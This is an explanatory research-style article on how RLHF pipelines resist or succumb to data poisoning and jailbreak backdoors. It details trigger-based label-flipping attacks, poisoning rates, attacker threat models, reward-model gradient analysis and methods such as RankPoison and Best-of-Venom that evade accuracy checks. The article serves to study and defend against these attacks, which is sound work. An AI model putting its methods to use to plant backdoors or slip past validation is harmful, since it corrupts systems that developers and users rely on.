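# Which design decisions in RLHF make language models resist poisoning and jailbreaks

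## What happens in an RLHF pipeline, and where can an attacker interfere?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. A developer shows people two answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and uses many thousands of these choices to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Developers have used RLHF to make models more helpful and to make them decline dangerous requests.

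Because people provide the training signal, some of them may tamper with it. Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a finished model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. People use "robustness" to mean resistance to either attack, but a design choice can help against one and do nothing about the other.

### One prompt through four stages

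Suppose a user types: "How can I read my partner's text messages without her knowing?"

A model that has only been through pre-training, where it learns to predict ordinary text, has no particular habit of answering questions. When asked one, it might continue with more questions in the style of a web forum, or with instructions for installing spyware. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful ones.

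The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training minimises −log π(y|x), where x is the prompt, y is the example answer and π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving y in response to x. An example answer might decline to help with the spying and suggest talking to the partner. After SFT the model replies in the right format, but Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe its answers as still unreliable. For example, it might decline seven times out of ten and explain the spyware the other three.

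The developer next samples two answers to the prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, a chosen answer (here the refusal) and a rejected answer (the spyware instructions). "Chosen" only means better than the other answer. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair may be correct, or neither. Annotators often mark their preference on a graded scale, with eight points in some early work, but training usually uses only which answer was preferred. Developers also like to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training, or a close relative, and loosely call such data on-policy. Strictly, on-policy training uses only answers sampled from the current policy (the language model being trained).

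The third stage turns these choices into numbers. A reward model is a network, usually the SFT model with a small extra output layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score r(x, y). Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

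$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model's loss, averaged over all pairs, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

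If the refusal scores +1 and the spyware instructions score −1, the difference is 2, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If someone swaps the chosen and rejected answers, which is called a label flip, the same scores give a loss of 2.13. The slope of the loss is then 0.88 instead of 0.12, so the flipped pair pushes the scores in the wrong direction about seven times as hard as the correctly labelled pair pushes them in the right one. The refusal still ends up with the higher score as long as correct labels on similar prompts outnumber the flipped ones. But an attacker can add a particular string, called a trigger, to the prompt of every flipped pair. The flipped labels may then be a small minority of the dataset but the only labels on prompts that contain the trigger. Misbehaviour that is planted this way during training and appears only when the trigger is present is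 called a backdoor.

In the fourth stage, policy optimisation, the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, however. Past a certain point its score keeps climbing while the answers themselves get worse, which is over-optimisation. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for departing from a fixed reference model, in most cases the SFT model:

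$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, π is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is the average of log(π/$\pi_{\text{ref}}$) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model almost never gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference model, and the KL penalty is β times $D_{\text{KL}}$.

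### The best possible policy, and three ways to approach it

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. In a simplified version of the text-message example, only the two answers exist and β is 1. The refusal had a probability of 0.70 under the SFT model. With scores of +1 for the refusal and −1 for the other answer, that rises to about 0.95. If poisoning has reversed the scores, it falls to 0.24, and the policy explains the spyware about three times out of four. A smaller β would give the reward more influence, whether or not it has been poisoned. An answer with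 zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

Developers cannot compute Z(x) in practice because it sums over every possible answer, so they use algorithms that approach the optimum without it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes limited updates that favour answers scoring higher than a second network, the value model, predicted. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model and instead compares the rewards of several sampled answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

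DPO follows from the exact solution by a short piece of algebra, which Lambert's textbook sets out in full. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the ratio of π* to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, that is, the factor by which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is identical for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of π*, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, turns the ratio into $\rho_\theta$, the trainable policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and leaves the DPO loss:

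$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

DPO's loss falls when training raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected answer's. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but the policy's own probabilities serve as that model. If an attacker swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a pair, the swapped pair changes the policy directly in DPO. In PPO, it must first change the reward model, which then affects the policy by scoring the answers the policy generates.

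Any immunity GRPO has to poisoned preferences comes from using a rule-based reward. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, treat GRPO as essentially immune because they describe it as having no learned reward model and scoring answers by fixed rules, such as whether a sum is right. GRPO is often used this way, but the algorithm doesn't require it. Lambert also gives its formula for rewards from a standard reward model, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoning in text-to-image models, lists GRPO among the routes by which corrupted preferences reach the trained model.

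### Who can interfere, and with what power

An attack is only as realistic as its threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can access or change. Six kinds of attacker recur in this literature.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of SFT data | Prompts and the full text of example answers | Preference labels, training code |
| Annotator | Prompts and the choice between two answers | The wording of the answers, the scores in policy optimisation |
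| User who sends feedback | Prompts and up or down votes | The wording of the answers, other people's data |
| Training platform | The customer's dataset and the code that trains on it | What the customer chooses to train for |
| Customer of a training service | Training tasks and the rewards | The sampling of answers and the optimiser |
| User at inference time | The prompt | Anything in training |

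An attacker who supplies SFT data has the most direct control over the model's wording, because the model learns to copy the supplied text. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, this attacker adds a trigger to a harmful prompt and replaces the refusal with a compliant answer. A poisoning rate, the share of a dataset that the attacker controls, is hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it refers to. Their SFT set held 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught refusal, and they calculated the rate as a share of the refusals. A 2% rate is therefore 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the whole set. They also allow for separate attackers at the SFT and preference stages who are unaware of each other, a case that testing one stage at a time would miss.

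Rando and Tramèr's attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as preferable. The attacker never writes an answer, and can influence PPO only indirectly because the reward model does the scoring at that stage. Rando and Tramèr assume, in the attacker's favour, that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for policy optimisation. Both assumptions match how the AI company Anthropic collected the dataset they used, with a single annotator writing each prompt and ranking the answers.

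Other work on preference data assumes an attacker with either more or less power than this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes data injection, where the attacker adds whole preference pairs, from label flips, where the attacker can only reverse which response is preferred in existing pairs. It also notes that honest annotators disagree and make mistakes, so a flipped label isn't suspicious in itself. It is much less clear how easily a hostile person could join an annotation workforce. *The Alignment Illusion* shows that developers crowdsource preference data at scale, but it treats the attacker's access to that workforce as an assumption rather than a verifiable claim.

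An attacker needs no special access when a developer trains on feedback from ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could only submit prompts and give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because the model writes every answer, the attacker has to prompt it to produce the unwanted text some of the time and then vote for that text. They report that a few hundred such interactions could plant false facts, fake financial news and a tendency towards insecure code. Their experiments on invented facts used a training set of 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One user of a popular service would contribute a far smaller share of the feedback. They argue that dilution may protect less than it seems to, and cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion.

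A training platform has access to the whole pipeline. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider a malicious or tampered software tool that detects customer data on a targeted topic, such as hate speech, and flips the labels on those pairs before training the reward model. This attack requires no dishonest annotators, and inspecting the data before upload would not reveal it. In *Bait* (2026), the attacker is the customer, who supplies the tasks and rewards and has an honest company's servers do the training. Quality control on annotators would not prevent this attack, because the customer already decides what earns a reward.

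Jailbreaks happen at inference time, when the user controls only the prompt. Some attackers write jailbreak prompts by hand, with no access to the model's internals. Others optimise them automatically on an open model whose weights they can inspect, and prompts found that way have also worked on closed models.

Backdoors and jailbreaks are both exploited through prompts, but a backdoor's trigger works only if someone has already tampered with the training data. Rando and Tramèr confirmed that adding their trigger to prompts had no effect on models trained on clean data. The distinction matters for judging design decisions, because RLHF can extend what a model learns from a modest number of comparisons to prompts that no annotator saw. Developers want this when they train a model to refuse, but it can also spread poisoned behaviour. In the 2023 experiment, the backdoor generalised to new topics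 after PPO but not after SFT alone.

### How researchers measure robustness

Poison first becomes visible in the reward model. The model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. To look for a backdoor, researchers add the trigger to the test prompts and measure accuracy again. Accuracy near 50% on triggered prompts means that the reward model does no better than chance, and accuracy well below 50% means that it tends to score the harmful answers higher. These results should be compared with the accuracy of a clean reward model, which falls short of 100% because people's judgements are noisy. Rando and Tramèr's clean model with 7 billion parameters reached 73%, with or without the trigger. Measuring accuracy without separating out the targeted prompts can hide an attack. When Entezami and Naseh flipped every pair on their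 targeted topics, the accuracy of one small reward model fell only from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of another from 66.7% to 63.4%.

A corrupt reward model need not produce a corrupt policy, so the policy needs a test of its own. The commonest is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\text{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big]$$

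$\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$ is the set of test prompts, $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the prompt $x$ after the attacker alters it, $\pi_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of unwanted behaviours. For a backdoor, the alteration is the trigger. The formula also covers jailbreaks, where the alteration is the jailbreak and the training data is clean. Backdoor researchers also report the rate without the trigger, because people would soon detect the attack if the model misbehaved all the time.

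Equal rates from two studies aren't the same finding if the studies used different methods to decide whether an answer falls in $\mathcal{B}$. Sanderson and colleagues inspected the answers by hand. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge free-form answers, and for multiple-choice questions they measured how far probability had shifted towards the planted option.

ASR also counts a vaguely compliant answer and a detailed one as equal successes. Scores from a clean reward model, one trained without poison, are more fine-grained. Rando and Tramèr had the finished model answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the scores. They deleted the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so that any difference came from the answers alone. This comparison can detect damage that ASR misses. Sanderson and colleagues found that heavier poisoning of the SFT data made triggered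 answers more harmful even where ASR barely changed. But the scores have no natural zero, and the reward model disagrees with human annotators on about a quarter of pairs, so the scores work best for comparing models under the same reward model.

A low attack success rate (ASR) for jailbreaks needs to be read alongside the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a process on Linux, apparently because of the word "kill".

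## How was RLHF found to be robust to poisoned labels?

The claim that RLHF is robust to poisoned feedback goes back to a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr. They planted a universal jailbreak backdoor, a single trigger that makes a model comply with any harmful request. Earlier researchers had poisoned SFT data with only about 100 examples, but for narrower goals, such as making a model write negatively about one chosen subject. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" because corrupting the finished model took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model.

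### Simulating a hostile annotator

Rando and Tramèr edited an existing dataset, Anthropic's harmless-base, because hiring annotators and training a series of models for them to rate would have cost too much. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data, a set of about 42,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model, tried to provoke it into harmful answers, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two replies. The dataset lists the other reply as chosen, so a reward model fitted to it learns to prefer the safer answer.

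To simulate an attack, Rando and Tramèr selected a random share of these comparisons, added a trigger to the end of each prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Poisoning 0.5% of harmless-base meant altering 212 pairs, and poisoning 10% meant altering 4,253.

They then ran the whole pipeline on two of Meta's open LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). For SFT they used the prompts and chosen answers from harmless-base and from a companion dataset about helpfulness, including the poisoned examples. They trained both the reward model and the policy from the resulting SFT model, using only harmless-base. PPO made one pass, or epoch, over the prompts that had trained the reward model, including those with triggers.

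### The reward model

The attacker wants a reward model that behaves normally on ordinary prompts and reverses its judgement when it reads the trigger. If $y_c$ is the answer an honest annotator would choose, $y_r$ the one they would reject, and $x+t$ the prompt with the trigger at the end, the aim is

$$r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(x+t,\,y_c) < r(x+t,\,y_r)$$

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 comparisons, with and without the trigger. The table shows the share of pairs on which each model scored the safer answer higher. The pair counts for poisoning rates between 0.5% and 10% are calculated from the size of the dataset.

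| Poisoning rate (share of harmless-base) | Flipped pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

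Poisoning barely changed the 7B reward model's accuracy without the trigger, so a developer who tested it on ordinary data would have seen nothing wrong. The 13B model's accuracy without the trigger also stayed within two points of its unpoisoned value.

An unpoisoned 7B model agrees with the annotators on about 73% of pairs, so reversing every judgement would lower its agreement to about 27%. With the trigger present, 212 flipped pairs took the 7B model about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal. The reversal was almost complete at 5% poison, which explains why doubling the poison to 10% added so little.

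Accuracy reflects only which answer scored higher, so Rando and Tramèr also measured the gap between the two scores. In an unpoisoned reward model, the gap between the safe and harmful answers was about the same with and without the trigger. As they added poison, the gaps with and without the trigger became negatively related. On pairs where the model had scored the safe answer furthest above the harmful one without the trigger, it began to score the harmful answer much higher with the trigger.

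The choice of trigger made little difference. Rando and Tramèr trained more 7B reward models with six other triggers, one of them a single token long, and all six worked. They also tested two alternatives to choosing the poisoned pairs at random. One flipped the pairs in which an unpoisoned reward model rated the harmful answer worst compared with the safe one, and the other flipped only conversations about murder. They concluded that neither did much better or worse than random selection. This holds at poisoning rates of 4% and above, where the three accuracies are within about two points of one another, but the results are less consistent at lower rates. Random selection did the most damage at 0.5% (42.5% accuracy, against 49.1% for the most harmful pairs and 54.4% for murder) and the least at 3% (38.2%, against 29.0% and 30.2%).

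### The policy

If the policy simply produced the answers its reward model scored highest, a few hundred flipped pairs might have been enough to corrupt it. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO against the poisoned reward models, then used an unpoisoned one to score each policy's answers to the 224 test prompts. PPO with clean data had already made both policies' answers much safer than the SFT models' answers.

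With poison at 4% or less, one epoch of PPO didn't produce a universal backdoor. At 5% the backdoor appeared in both policies, and at 10% it was more pronounced. Between 4% and 5%, the accuracy of the 7B reward model on triggered pairs fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%. A reward model that was wrong on about 70% of triggered pairs was therefore not enough to corrupt the policy. Rando and Tramèr point out that extra poison both makes the reward model more confident in its wrong judgements and gives PPO more prompts on which a harmful answer earns a high reward. The two effects increase together in their main runs, so we can't tell from those runs which one caused the backdoor in the policy.

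The 5% figure is also approximate. It is the lowest tested rate at which the scores with and without the trigger clearly differed. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, a study of poisoning in DPO, puts the requirement for PPO at 4%.

The same researchers later used much more poison when they needed reliable backdoors. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find hidden triggers in five 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. The researchers poisoned 25% of the comparisons for each model, although they repeat that 5% is enough for a successful attack. The models' average scores on the contest's validation prompts ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 without a trigger and from −12.1 to −5.1 with it.

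The average score on prompts without the trigger held steady as Rando and Tramèr increased the amount of poison. But these scores measure harmlessness, so a useless answer can still score well. In the sample answers they published, the unpoisoned policies often answered harmful requests with "Sorry, what?", and the policies trained with 10% poison often replied with only an ellipsis. A developer would probably notice a chatbot that did this, so the attack could be detected even if the average score held steady.

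### Which changes moved the threshold?

Rando and Tramèr varied several parts of the experiment to see whether the attack could succeed with less poisoned data. Most of these tests used the 7B policy and a 3% poisoning rate, at which the standard attack had failed.

With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded when PPO ran for two epochs instead of one. The backdoor was still weaker than the one from a single epoch at 5%, even though the policy had seen more triggered prompts (about 2,550, counting repeats, against 2,130). Rando and Tramèr took this to mean that the proportion of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. Another possible reason is that the 3% reward model rewarded the backdoor behavior less reliably. With random poisoning at that rate, its accuracy on triggered prompts was 38.2%, ten points further from a full reversal than at 5%.

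The attack also succeeded at 3%, rather than 5%, when all the poisoned conversations were about murder. The resulting backdoor worked well on requests about murder but had only a limited effect on other kinds of harm. When all the flipped labels concern one topic, they make up much more than 3% of that topic's comparisons, so it isn't surprising that an attacker who cares only about that topic needs fewer of them.

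They also ran PPO with the most harmful pairs at a 3% poisoning rate and plotted the scores, but drew no separate conclusion about whether selecting those pairs helped. An attacker would find this selection hard to copy because it relied on a reward model already trained on the clean data.

Rando and Tramèr suspected that a policy trained only to be harmless might learn to dodge every question, and that this habit could be blocking the backdoor. They trained a reward model and a policy on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the backdoor generalised no better. The test gives little evidence about whether helpfulness data would protect a model, because with 3% of the labels poisoned there was no working backdoor for it to weaken.

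Model size made no visible difference either, since poisoning about 5% of the labels was enough to compromise both the 7B and 13B policies. Rando and Tramèr used 7B reward models throughout this stage to save money, so the comparison varied only the size of the policy, and by less than a factor of two.

Finally, Rando and Tramèr left out PPO and trained 7B models by SFT alone on the data with 5% and 10% poison. The trigger no longer worked across the test prompts. They concluded that PPO spreads the backdoor to requests and topics that the attacker had not poisoned. This suggests that PPO makes large amounts of poison more dangerous, even though it makes small amounts ineffective.

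Rando and Tramèr overgeneralize when they state in a plain-language summary that RLHF can enable universal backdoors but SFT cannot. Their SFT attacker could only choose which of two existing answers the model would copy. When Sanderson and colleagues let an attacker write compliant answers, 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 90% after SFT alone, though the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts.

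### What might explain the resistance?

Rando and Tramèr offer three explanations for the policy's resistance: the poison has to survive two training stages, the attacker can't write the policy's answers, and RLHF already copes with noisy labels. They have the most evidence for the first. They tested the reward model and the policy separately and found that poison that had clearly affected the reward model failed to reach the policy. This shows that the resistance arises during policy optimisation, but not what causes it.

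The experiments didn't test whether the attacker's lack of control over the answers protects the model. That would have required a comparison with a second attacker who could insert answers during PPO, with everything else unchanged. The run with SFT alone doesn't isolate this effect, because it also removed PPO and the reward model.

Honest annotators often disagree. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, yet training still worked. Rando and Tramèr suggest that a method that tolerates so many honest errors may also tolerate hostile ones. This remains a hypothesis because they never varied the amount of honest noise, and their own results count against it. Labels enter the pipeline through the reward model, where 212 flipped pairs were enough to do serious damage. Honest errors are spread across many kinds of prompts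 and partly cancel out, whereas the attacker's flips all push in the same direction on triggered prompts.

### How far does the 5% figure apply?

The attack was easier than it might be in practice because it relied on nobody checking the labels and on PPO reusing the annotators' prompts. If a developer used new prompts for PPO, the policy would never see the trigger during PPO and so would earn no reward for misbehaving after it. The backdoor could then reach the policy only through the poisoned SFT data, or if something PPO learned from other prompts happened to carry over. In that case, an attacker may well need more than the estimated 5%.

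The experiment also made the attacker weaker, because Anthropic's own model had written the answers in harmless-base in reply to other people's prompts. The attacker therefore couldn't try out prompts on the LLaMA-2 models and keep the ones that worked best. Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might behave differently if annotators rated answers from the model under attack while it was still training, but they could not estimate how much this would change the threshold.

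The poison in the SFT data is a more serious complication. Rando and Tramèr say they left it in for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they give no figures for that case. Using the same harmless-base comparisons with newer models, Sanderson and colleagues found an attack success rate near zero when they poisoned 5% of the preference pairs and kept the SFT data clean. Their models and training settings were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier claim, but Rando and Tramèr's backdoor at 5% may have depended partly on what the model had already learned during SFT.

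The threshold was also found using one version of a delicate training process. Rando and Tramèr adjusted the KL coefficient and the length of training to keep the policies from collapsing into empty or rambling answers, but some still did. They tested one kind of attack on models with at most 13 billion parameters, and they call for tests on larger models with better data.

They also describe a rate of 5% as probably impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on how many people do the labelling. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of their data, or about 4% each on average. Two hostile workers from that group, or one unusually productive one, might have been able to reach 5%, although the average includes the helpfulness comparisons and any one person's share of harmless-base could have been higher or lower. Bai and colleagues chose which workers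 to keep by the quality of their writing and didn't check how well their labels agreed with anyone else's. Reversed labels could therefore have gone unnoticed, although someone reading the conversations might have noticed that many prompts ended with the same odd string.

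## Why are reward models easy to poison, and what makes them harder to mislead?

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, training on 212 flipped pairs moved a reward model most of the way to reversing its judgement on triggered prompts, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed steady. The Bradley–Terry loss can explain both results.

### How hard one flipped pair pulls

As before, $y_c$ is the answer an honest annotator would choose. Write Δ for the gap between the scores, $r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$. The loss is −log σ(Δ) if the label is correct and −log σ(−Δ) if an attacker has flipped it. Differentiating with respect to the reward model's parameters, φ, gives

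$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\phi\Delta, \qquad \nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_{\text{flipped}} = +\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\nabla_\phi\Delta$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a correct pair widens the gap and a flipped pair narrows it. The flipped pair's gradient is larger by a factor of $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$. A gap of 2 gives the factor of about seven from the text-message example, and a gap of 4 gives about 55. As a reward model gets better at separating two answers, it learns less from another correct label and more from a wrong one.

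Even so, scattered flips do little harm. If an attacker flips a share p of otherwise identical pairs, the opposing pulls balance when (1 − p)σ(−Δ) = pσ(Δ), which means that

$$\Delta = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With 5% of the labels flipped, the right answer still ends up scoring about 2.9 higher than the wrong one. The wrong answer scores higher only when most of the labels are flipped, which can happen on prompts that contain a trigger.

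### Why a trigger leaves ordinary accuracy alone

To see what a trigger costs in ordinary accuracy, consider a toy reward model in which a list of numbers, f(x, y), describes the prompt and the answer. The weights w turn this list into a score. A second set of weights, v, comes into play only when the prompt contains the trigger, which the switch s(x) records as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$r(x,y) = \big(w + s(x)\,v\big)\cdot f(x,y)$$

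If d is the difference between the two answers' descriptions, $f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r)$, then the gap is Δ = (w + s(x)v)·d. The gradients for v are

$$\nabla_v\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = 0, \qquad \nabla_v\mathcal{L}_{\text{flipped}} = \sigma(\Delta)\,d$$

Clean pairs have no trigger, so only the flipped pairs affect v, and they all push it in the same direction. If v reaches −2w, the model reverses its ranking of every triggered pair, while its scores on ordinary prompts still depend only on w.

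The flipped pairs also pull w in the wrong direction, which is the only way they can harm ordinary accuracy in the toy model. This pull fades as the backdoor forms, because σ(Δ) shrinks once v has grown enough to make Δ negative on triggered pairs. A smaller share of poison slows the growth of v, so a short training run or a penalty on large weights might leave the backdoor only partly formed. But the clean pairs provide no evidence against the backdoor, however large a majority they are.

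A trigger works only if it makes the reward model score answers by a different rule, which a neural network can learn to do. If the trigger only added the same bonus to every answer, the bonus would cancel in Δ. Unlike the toy model, real networks don't reserve weights for a trigger, so clean pairs affect all the parameters. Rando and Tramèr's figures are still close to the toy model's predictions.

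Validation data without triggers can't expose this backdoor, and it may not reveal an attack even on prompts it contains. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy of 73%, 0.5% of the validation pairs are of the targeted kind, and the attack reverses every judgement on them. Accuracy on those pairs falls to 27%, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.23 percentage points. With 2,200 validation pairs, the standard error from the choice of test examples alone is about 0.95 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

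### Poisoning without an odd string

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that an attacker targeting a single answer needs to flip few preference labels. The attacker could see the whole dataset but could only flip labels in existing comparisons, either to promote the answer so that it outscored the others or to demote it. The researchers fine-tuned a reward model from LLaMA-7B on the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public set of about 30,000 comparisons.

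Flipping 0.3% of these labels, or roughly 90 pairs, gave a 100% success rate in both directions and barely changed the reward model's test accuracy. For promotion, Wu and colleagues chose the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. They attribute much of the result to the dataset, which covers a fairly narrow range of prompts and contains many identical answers, so an attacker can reverse most of the evidence about one answer by flipping few labels. Promotion was harder on simulated robot-control tasks, where the comparisons are between movements. With 10% of labels flipped, the best attack reached a success rate of about 90% on one task and just over 50% on the other two. The language-model result comes from a single run because repeating it would have cost too much.

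Wu and colleagues then ran RLHF with poisoned reward models. This time they chose the target answer at random, and an unpoisoned policy produced it less than 1% of the time. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5%. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor failed at similar poisoning rates, but it had to make the policy comply with every kind of harmful request, whereas this attack needed only one chosen response.

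An attacker can also target a general property of answers, such as their length. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues flipped labels to make a model give longer answers, which would cost more because providers usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word). Their attack, RankPoison, selects flips that favour length while limiting damage to safety. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on harmlessness labels from the larger, 330,000-pair version of the PKU dataset. RankPoison made 73.1% of answers longer than the unpoisoned model's, compared with 57.1% for random flips, and raised the average length from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%.

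In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used a common question word as the trigger, so many correctly labelled prompts contained it. This violated the toy model's assumption that clean data never contains the trigger, but the attack still worked on the reward model.

| Measure | No trigger: clean → poisoned | With trigger: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer answer higher | 43.6% → 44.3% | 32.9% → 64.8% |
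| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.7% → 70.1% | 71.0% → 60.2% |
| Policy's average answer length, in tokens | 62 → 71 | 65 → 81 |
| Policy's answers that a moderation model rated harmful | 8.5% → 14.3% | 1.9% → 2.6% |

On triggered prompts, the clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in about a third of pairs, and the poisoned one in about two-thirds. Without the trigger, the reward model's two accuracy figures hardly changed, but the policy's answers became longer and more often harmful. When Wang and colleagues chose the triggered flips at random instead, the share of harmful answers on ordinary prompts rose to 19.6%, again with no loss of reward-model accuracy on those prompts. Some of that increase may be variation between PPO runs. Even so, a developer who approved these reward models based on their accuracy would have misjudged the policies trained with them.

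### When the attacker can write the answers

An attacker who only flips labels is limited to the answers already in the dataset. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who adds complete preference pairs to a public dataset to make a model mention a chosen organisation, product or group of people, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The paper tests six targets with both sentiments on two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks. Google's PaLM 2 language model wrote the poisoned answers to resemble the originals.

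Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs to 349,000 comparisons taken from Reddit votes (1%), and 2,000 to 44,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data (4.6%). On both datasets, the reward models' average accuracy on clean pairs stayed within 0.1 points of its unpoisoned value. But when the researchers paired a poisoned answer with the one people had originally preferred, the poisoned models scored the poisoned answer higher in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset and sentiment. The models had never seen that comparison in training, because every injected pair that promoted a poisoned answer set it against something worse.

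Poisoning doesn't explain all of that preference. On the Reddit data, a clean reward model already scored the poisoned answers higher 65% of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes better than the average commenter. On Anthropic's data, the clean model scored them higher 22% of the time and the poisoned model 88%. This is much stronger evidence that the injected pairs caused the change.

The gradient argument also applies here, although the attack has no trigger in the prompt. Few ordinary answers mention Coca-Cola, so the reward model has few clean pairs from which to learn how to score a mention. Because only one of the two answers in a poisoned pair contains the mention, a simple bonus for it doesn't cancel when the two rewards are subtracted.

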